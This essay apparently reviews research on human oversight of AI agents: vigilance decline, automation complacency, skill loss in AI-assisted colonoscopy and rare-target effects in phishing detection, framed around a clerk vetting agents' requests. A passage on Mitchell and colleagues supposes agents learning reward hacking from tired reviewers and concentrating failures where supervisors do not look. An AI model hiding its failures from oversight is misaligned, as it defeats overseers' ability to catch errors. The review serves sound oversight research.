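Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure makes people more alert. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. They suggest that one success may be enough to restore misplaced trust, but caution that the second group had only six people.

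There are two more reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If alertness simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Also, the 12 and the 1 add up to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, while the paper's overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

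People who said they had used agents a great deal were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects than people who had used them less. This finding bears most directly on whether long use of agents erodes the ability to check their work, because erosion should have made the heavy users worse. Skill in Python did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

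This is only weak evidence against the worry. With 36 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest decline. Heavy users of agents may also be better programmers to begin with, which would hide any harm from using agents. Only a study that followed the same people over months could rule this out.

Participants also got better during the session. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, whereas Anthropic's late testers did worse than its early ones. An obvious difference is that Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how their first three solutions had done. Participants did extra checks about as often in both rounds, but the checks revealed the defect more often in the second. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but the improvement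 remained after the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty. Repetition may do less damage, or even help, when people find out what they missed, but someone who approves a harmful request at work may not find out for weeks.

### Deception by an outsider

In both Anthropic's test and *Looks Fine to Me*, people checked the work of their own agent and knew what the task was. The clerk knows less about a request from a colleague's agent. Neither study tested deception by an outsider. Unlike a dangerous command or a programming error, a fraudulent request is designed to win trust, with a story that the recipient is likely to believe.

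*Are You Sure?* comes closer, because its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had turned against them. When their only warning was a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time. But nearly all of them already used AI agents at least occasionally. With so few non-users for comparison, the study can't show whether using agents had made participants easier to deceive.

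## Does attention fade over a long run of routine requests?

Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% came from comparing different testers, whereas vigilance experiments follow the same people through a long session. The first vigilance experiments grew out of a wartime problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines.

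### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the much simpler display that Mackworth used in place of the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. About one movement in a hundred was therefore a signal. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

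The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually over the next hour and a half. Later experiments showed a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

The decline was also easy to reverse. Participants who rested for half an hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Telling people in advance to expect more signals at a particular time had no effect. Noyes adds that Mackworth's participants did better with shorter sessions, with feedback and, in the short term, with amphetamines.

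Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and called the decline "more presumed than established". With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially complete within 35 minutes. It was larger with moving signals, such as a clock hand, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. If that is right, part of the decline has nothing to do with attention and would not affect somebody reading emails.

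### What makes the decline steeper

The strongest influence seems to be the *event rate*, the number of things per minute that a person must inspect, whether or not they are signals. The National Academies' chapter reports that when events come quickly, people detect fewer signals and usually get worse faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. People also do better when signals come at regular intervals, and they do worse when the harmless events are irregular, probably because they can no longer rest briefly between events.

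It also matters whether a task relies on memory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from that one sound. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell for everyone, but sensitivity fell only for people who had to rely on memory and heard 30 sounds a minute.

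A clerk who tries to remember a supplier's usual account number is doing the second kind of task. Showing the old and new numbers side by side makes the task more like the first kind.

In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions, not only in those with Parasuraman's combination. The average effect size was 0.71, where zero would mean no decline. For fast tasks with letters, digits or other symbols, it was 0.76 when people had to compare each item with something in memory and 0.47 when everything they needed was in view. This gives some support to showing both account numbers, but the 0.76 comes from only five conditions. One task in the pool, spotting the zeros in a series of blurred digits, is also very different from judging an email.

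The decline occurs even when signals aren't extremely rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and tried to spot the ones that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. They detected fewer of these as time went on, even though between 10% and 20% of the images stayed on longer.

### Do people lose sensitivity or become more cautious?

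Researchers have argued about this since 1963, when two experiments had opposite results. A survey of about 30 further studies in the 1970s found that people nearly always adopted a stricter criterion as time passed, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell less often, and by about 20% when it did. Later work by See and colleagues suggested that sensitivity falls much more often than the survey had found.

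Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016, objecting, as Skinner and Giesbrecht do, that false alarms are often too rare to fall much further. To get around this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in words for other creatures, which are easier to mistake for targets. When they analysed only the targets and these lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

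Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. Newer work has mostly weakened the case for lost sensitivity. Researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that counts lapses separately, and found that moments when people failed to respond at all better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in the title of a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

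This suggests that after a long run of requests, the clerk may want more evidence before querying one, or may not really read some of them, but can probably still recognise a suspicious request when reading it properly.

People might become more cautious during a session because they tend to start by overestimating how many signals there will be, and so report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, which reduces false alarms but also means they miss some real signals. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, found strong support for this explanation. If this is right, part of the decline comes from people correcting their initial overestimate.

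### Why attention might fade

The most popular explanation is that watching drains a limited supply of mental resources. Grier (2003) points out that people who have done vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload. Psychologists used to think these tasks were boring but easy. If the supply is limited, other demanding work should drain it too. A clerk who has spent two hours reconciling accounts would then examine the next agent request less well than the first one of the morning. A rest would help, but switching to another hard task would not help much.

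Another explanation is boredom. Monotony understimulates people, so their minds wander and they miss signals. This predicts nearly the opposite for the clerk, who should do better when requests are mixed with other work and worst when there is little to do but wait for the next one.

According to a third group of theories, people shift their attention, often without realising it, to whatever seems more worth the effort. In an early version, from 1963, observers keep deciding whether to look at the display at all. In a recent one, Rubinstein's *dynamic-allocation resource theory*, people start conserving mental resources before they run out, by searching faster and reporting fewer targets. A clerk with an invoice run due at noon might therefore skim an agent's request even when the clerk isn't tired. The clerk should also be able to regain attention without resting if something makes the requests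 seem important again.

The effect of Mackworth's telephone message is hard to explain with the first theory, because encouragement can't restore a depleted resource. The third theory explains it better, although a ringing telephone would also relieve boredom. But people who expected more signals at a particular time had a good reason to pay attention then, and it made no difference. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that their importance varies with the task. They are probably right, but that makes it harder to use the theories to predict what will happen in an office.

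### What happens to airport baggage screeners?

Baggage screeners are a better comparison for the clerk than Mackworth's participants. They do real work, inspect complicated images and decide, within limits, how long to look. Airports constantly test them by projecting pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In Europe, screeners have to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes, a limit that seems to come from vigilance research rather than from studies of baggage screening.

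Some studies do find a decline. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) studied certified screeners who inspected images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Detections and false alarms fell between the first hour and the fourth. Sensitivity, the ability to tell threats from harmless items, stayed the same, so the screeners had become more reluctant to report a threat.

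The largest study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), used two years of records from a European airport, covering 1,482 screeners' decisions on 642,035 test images. The hit rate fell during sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect per minute. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers improved detection but did not slow the decline.

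But the decline was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in time on the task lowered the hit rate by about 0.3 percentage points, from roughly 87%. The same model implies that a screener one standard deviation below average would have a hit rate of about 80%. An airport would gain far more from choosing and training its screeners well than from shortening their sessions.

Other studies found no general decline. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners did a simulated task for an hour, and their performance did not decline whether or not they took breaks, although breaks made them less distressed. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned screeners at a working airport to sessions of up to 60 minutes or about 20 minutes for four months. The final groups of 22 and 19 people had almost identical average hit rates,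 at 85.5% and 85.7%.

Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15% of images. An earlier airport study, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. When they worked more slowly, it stayed steady.

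The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. The results for the later minutes therefore come mostly from people who felt able to go on, which may hide some of the decline. A clerk with a full inbox, or a programmer whose agent is waiting for an answer, may feel less free to stop.

The decline was worst when there were many bags, whereas boredom should have made it worst when there were few. Drained mental resources would explain that, but they should also make people slower, and Buser and colleagues' screeners got faster and sent fewer bags to be searched. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues found much the same in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, where people searching simulated baggage became quicker and more likely to answer that no target was there. Both airport teams conclude that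 Rubinstein's theory fits best. However, Latscha and colleagues can't explain why screeners sped up on the threats they missed but hardly at all on those they caught.

Neither airport team could measure false alarms, so they don't know whether screeners became less able to see threats or less willing to report them.

### From watching a clock to answering requests

Mackworth's double jump was over in a second, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas an email or a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. This difference could matter a great deal, because the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, concluded that detections do not decline at all when signals stay in view.

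Office work also has plenty of interruptions. In one early experiment with a clock-like device, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The clerk's forty requests arrive about twelve minutes apart over an eight-hour day, with other work in between, so handling them is hardly a vigil. Answering all forty at the end of the day would be more like one, and a programmer who approves a command every ten seconds for an hour is closer still.

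Complicated tasks don't always produce a decline either. The National Academies' chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed many signals throughout.

A drawback of letting people set their own pace is that they can rush. Mackworth's pointer moved at a fixed pace, but the baggage screeners could shorten their searches, and someone answering requests can approve one in a second. The screener studies suggest that during a long, fast run of requests, people will approve more quickly, query less and catch somewhat fewer harmful requests. The effect should be larger when they have to compare each request with something they remember.

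The drop Anthropic reported is much larger than any in the airport studies. The worst fall in those studies was from 94% to 87%, whereas Anthropic's late testers stopped less than a third as many commands as its early ones. Attention may fade much more with permission prompts than with baggage, but it seems more likely that a good part of the gap has another cause, such as careless testers getting through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

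### Why this doesn't predict erosion over months

The vigilance decrement alone gives little reason to expect the clerk to be worse at spotting fraud after a year of agents' requests. If half an hour's rest restores performance, a night's sleep should too, so the decline shouldn't build up from day to day.

Practice may even help. Teichner cites two studies in which people missed considerably fewer signals as they gained experience, and Gawron (2019) notes in *The Watching* that newly trained operators' performance declines much more during a watch than that of experienced ones. Over the four months of Buser and colleagues' study, the hit rate rose slightly among screeners who worked the longer sessions and did not change noticeably among the others.

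The system told those screeners about the test images as they worked, an advantage the clerk lacks. Such feedback reduces the vigilance decrement and reminds people that there is something to find. Teichner also suspected that people try less hard with each new session, which would work against the benefits of practice, but this was only a hunch from taking part in such experiments.

People's expectations about how often signals occur could last much longer than fatigue. People who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, even after signals become rare, so at least some of what they learn lasts beyond the session. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" in which an observer who reports fewer signals comes to believe there are fewer, and so becomes more reluctant to report the next one. A weekend off would not break that circle, since a rested clerk can still believe that fraud never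 happens. Researchers have mostly studied this within single sessions, so it is only a guess that the effect builds up over months. It would be easy to test by planting false requests on Friday afternoons and Monday mornings for a year. If the clerk caught more on Mondays but the Monday figure kept falling, tiredness could explain the difference between the days but not the decline over the year.

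## Does a reliable agent make people check less and lose the skill of checking?

Even a well-rested clerk may approve an agent's request without reading it because the agent has been right all year. This is called automation complacency, and the clerk could still start checking again at any time. A clerk who had lost the skill of checking would miss the fraud even after reading the request carefully. The evidence that people check less is much stronger than the evidence that they lose the skill.

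### Complacency in a flight simulator

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

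After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently with either routine.

Fading attention is a poor explanation here, although the vigilance decrement also takes about twenty minutes to appear. People did well when they had nothing to do but monitor, which should have been the most monotonous condition, and had trouble when other work competed for their attention. Interruptions can help someone watching a dull display by providing a rest, but a clerk who approves requests while reconciling accounts doesn't get that rest.

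*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay more attention to the ones that need them and less to the ones the automation seems to be handling. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't stop it, so a senior clerk's long experience with payments would not protect against it.

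Complacency seems to be reversible. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that occasionally handing control back to the operator can prevent complacency. That would be hard to explain if operators had lost the ability to monitor.

*Automation bias* is a related problem, in which people rely on a system's advice when it is wrong. They may do what the system recommends, or overlook something because the system raised no alarm. If an agent summarised a supplier's email and left out the new account number, the clerk would make an error of omission by not opening the email. If the agent recommended paying the new account and the clerk did so, that would be an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

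Some medical evidence supports this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. In experiments with medical images, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

### When it makes sense to check less

Someone who checks a reliable system as often as an unreliable one wastes time. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a proper check takes two minutes and catches 80% of harmful requests. A clerk who checked every request would spend about 42 hours for each harmful one caught, which comes to about $1,700 at $40 an hour. That would be worth spending if the typical harm were a $20,000 payment to a thief, but not if it were an invoice charged to the wrong cost centre. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, each catch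 would cost about $17,000, and the clerk would have good reason to check only the largest payments and any change of bank details.

Checking less is therefore a fault only when people skip checks that were worth making. To show that they did, a researcher has to know how much effort the checks would have taken and what they would have prevented.

The flight simulator results hint that people's choices were not purely sensible. Someone who divided their attention well would watch a consistently poor routine most closely. Yet people did worse in the constant conditions, and in one of those the routine caught a low share of malfunctions. The consistency itself may have made people relax, even when the routine performed poorly.

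A sensible policy also requires estimating risk correctly, and the clerk can misjudge the risk of fraud by relying on an agent's record. A year without mistakes is good evidence that the colleague's agent does its job well, but very little evidence of how often somebody else will imitate it. A good record may even make the agent more attractive to imitate.

### The same work with a different author

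*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check an agent's work less when they think of the agent as an employee. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

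Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The drafts were the same whatever the label.

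The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines *recall*, the share of the planted errors that the manager caught, and *precision*, the share of the manager's flags that marked a real error. F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a manager can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious mistake.

Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts had an average F1 of 0.48 and caught about 41% of the errors. Attributing the drafts to an AI employee or a human employee instead made practically no difference overall. The average F1 was 0.004 lower for the AI employee and 0.001 higher for the human employee.

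The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts. Their F1 was 0.069 (about 16%) lower when the drafts came from an AI employee than when they came from a tool, and they caught about 30% of the errors instead of 37%. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that when something goes wrong at one manager's organisation, people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" about its agent, Kevin.

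This result is tentative because it comes from a subgroup in an experiment with no overall effect. If the 23% share held among the people analysed, each label had only about 60 such managers. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, since managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But so had Alex, and these managers reviewed Alex's drafts no worse than the tool's, so length of service alone can't explain the difference.

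Managers also asked for a second reviewer more often when the work was labeled as an AI employee's, which Wiles and colleagues also count as weaker oversight. When asking could cost them money, 50% of managers reviewing a tool's work asked, and the AI-employee label raised this by 22 percentage points. However, the rules rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, which was true of the average manager. The label made these managers' decisions about a second review fit their own performance better, by about 17 points. They found fewer errors themselves but were more willing to get help. Whether that leaves a firm worse off depends on whether the second reviewer reads the document or assumes that the first one did.

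The experiment varied what managers believed about the author, not how long they had worked with agents, so it offers only a rough comparison on that point. With the other two labels, managers at firms that had agents on their charts scored about 0.025 lower than managers elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the managers at firms with agents, 66% said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. This is weak evidence because the two kinds of firm differ in size and industry, but it gives no clear sign that working alongside agents had damaged managers' ability to review.

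### Colonoscopy without the AI

To find out whether people lose the skill of checking, researchers have to take the system away and see how well they do without it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

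Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

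The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and in 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

If the AI caused this, three months were enough to weaken a skill that doctors had practised for decades. But Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

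Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months before. Either the AI failed to make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

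### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the original study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the fall is not a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias, a momentary failure of judgement, from what they call *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and spend their effort elsewhere, for example on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as hospitals keep up the skills doctors need when the tool fails, and they suggest regular practice with the AI off.

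The argument is reasonable for medicine, but there is no evidence from the Polish centres that doctors did anything better with the attention they saved. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more concerned, citing an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. They infer that people start to look for the system's markings instead of for growths. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

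*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) tested more directly for a lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

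| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI again | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On some days, with AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After the AI had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed by more than chance could explain. Among the experienced doctors, three found growths more often after the AI was removed and three found them less often.

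However, the study is too small to rule out some loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline was real but temporary. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, so on days without it they may have searched less thoroughly out of a habit formed on days with it. The Norwegian doctors, by contrast, knew the AI was gone for good. If that explanation is right, the decline in Poland was closer to complacency than to lost skill.

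A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years while they worked both with and without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors switched between working with and without AI, so the result is also evidence against the idea that switching makes doctors worse. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

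Learning with AI may even improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors.

Sánchez's review, based on a search of four databases in July and August 2026, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. Sánchez calls this finding a "signal", meaning that it rests on one study or on a design that leaves room for other explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese results make lasting loss look less likely than the Polish figures first suggested, though still possible.

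### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than any of these results. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on. The operator is then needed in the rare, difficult situations they are least prepared for.

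Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents. Someone who approves an agent's plan has fewer chances to look for evidence or consider alternatives than someone who makes the plan. The skills needed to judge plans therefore weaken, and newcomers may never learn them. Agents also produce more material than anyone can read, so supervisors use shortcuts, such as assuming that a program is correct because it passes its tests.

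The paper adds a step to Bainbridge's irony. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next round of supervision worse. The paper compares this to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its supervisor wouldn't inspect might even confine its failures to those parts.

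If this happens, agents would be more dangerous to rely on than the routine in the flight simulator, which did not adapt to what participants overlooked. But Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility. To show that it exists, a researcher would have to find that errors are harder to spot in plans from agents trained on tired people's approvals than in plans from agents trained on alert people's approvals.

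Mitchell and colleagues answer two objections besides the one that people will adapt. One is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did, will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them in detail, and that they help only someone who still has the judgement to evaluate them. No display can eliminate the fatigue of a long session either.

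The reply is right about fatigue but probably too pessimistic about displays. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most detailed permission prompt helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, though it is unclear whether they would have kept reading it after several hundred decisions.

The other objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that regulations require oversight now. They also argue that training on human preferences isn't a reliable fix if the people giving feedback have stopped scrutinising what they approve.

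Even if developers succeeded, only part of the worry would go away. A well-behaved agent would give its own user less to catch, but the clerk would still have to deal with fraudsters posing as agents.

The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" covers both reduced attention and lost ability, but the evidence for reduced attention is much stronger. Experiments support it, at least for people who have other work to do. The paper's evidence for lost ability is mostly indirect. The colonoscopy studies are more direct because they measure how well people find things without help, but their results conflict.

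### How much does a missed polyp reveal about a missed fraud?

The comparison with colonoscopy fits better for agents that screen or summarise requests before anyone sees them, as the purchasing agent at Farmlands does with suppliers' emails. The AI in the colonoscopy studies did part of the doctor's own searching, so the doctor could get out of practice. Similarly, staff who see only a summary get little practice at reading the original requests. An agent that emails the clerk does none of the clerk's checking. It gives the clerk more requests to check, and a clerk who reads them might get better at recognising normal ones.

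People also have less skill to lose at detecting deception than doctors have at finding adenomas, because they do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. A decline in that ability would make little difference to a firm's losses.

The clerk could lose the knowledge needed to judge whether a message is plausible. A clerk who has written to a supplier for years knows who normally handles its invoices and how often it changes banks. If an agent takes over that correspondence, the clerk's knowledge will go out of date and a new clerk will never acquire it. This resembles the part of Bainbridge's irony about losing track of what is going on. It could happen even if the clerk's eyesight, reasoning and general suspicion of strangers stayed the same. The colonoscopy studies did not test for anything like it.

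Complacency is easier to apply to fraud, because it depends more on competing work and trust in a system than on what the person is looking for. A clerk who has stopped opening the emails behind an agent's summaries will miss a fraudulent change of bank details as easily as a typing error. The clerk may be worse off than the doctor in one respect, because adenomas don't change when doctors rely on AI, but a fraudster who learns that staff read only the summary can write an email that the agent will summarise as routine.

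## Are harmful requests harder to spot when they are rare?

A clerk who reads every email may still miss a fraud because frauds are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where *prevalence* is the share of cases that contain a target. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it shouldn't improve with rest. Agents could make it worse, because every genuine request they add makes fraudulent requests a smaller share.

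### Rare targets in visual search

In a typical visual search experiment, people look at a series of cluttered pictures and say whether each contains a target, such as a T among many Ls. Researchers usually put a target in about half the pictures. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets much rarer. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's team later had people look for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays, and misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

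Wolfe explains the effect with two thresholds. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion), and they give up searching sooner. A clerk affected in both ways would need stronger signs of fraud before querying a request, and might approve it after reading the sender and the amount but not the account number.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that some weaker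 results were never published. Fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons had usable data.

Some researchers doubt that a stricter criterion is the main cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty answers that people correct when given the chance. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, point out that people sometimes fail to recognise a rare target even when they look straight at it. Haste therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to inattention, based on a study of 60 people.

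Most of these experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of the pictures, far more often than most clerks see a fraud. An airport-screening game included much rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players evidently responded to the rarity of each item, not just to how often they saw illegal items overall. By the same logic, a clerk who catches fake invoices every month might still miss a fraudulent change of bank details from a colleague's agent. However, players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of the gap.

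### Experiments with phishing emails

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested whether the effect extends to email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, so a fivefold drop in that rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount from any starting point. If that pattern continued, people would do even worse at one attack in a thousand emails, but three attack rates are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

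The experiment was also small. It had 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. At the 1% rate, each person received three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks comes from 11 people and 33 attack emails.

In a master's thesis at San José State University, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails, and more of them. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away private information such as passwords, made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant checked. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they missed phishing emails, how well they told them apart from legitimate ones (sensitivity), or how readily they judged an email to be phishing (criterion).

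Wei's study could easily have overlooked a real effect of rarity, because seeing how someone handles only a handful of phishing emails gives a very rough estimate of how many they would miss. Wei also did not account for how well participants knew English. The results may also differ from Sawyer and Hancock's because Wei's participants only had to look for phishing, whereas Sawyer and Hancock's were doing clerical work. In the flight simulator experiments on complacency, too, people monitored well until they had other work to do.

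Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people sorted emails into legitimate and not legitimate. When phishing was rarer, people were worse at telling the two apart (their sensitivity, or d′, fell). This is unexpected because in visual search, rarity mostly changes the criterion, which is how readily people report a target. Perhaps people stopped reading some of the emails properly, which also lowers measured d′. Detection was close to chance in all three experiments, although participants were overconfident and did not find the task hard.

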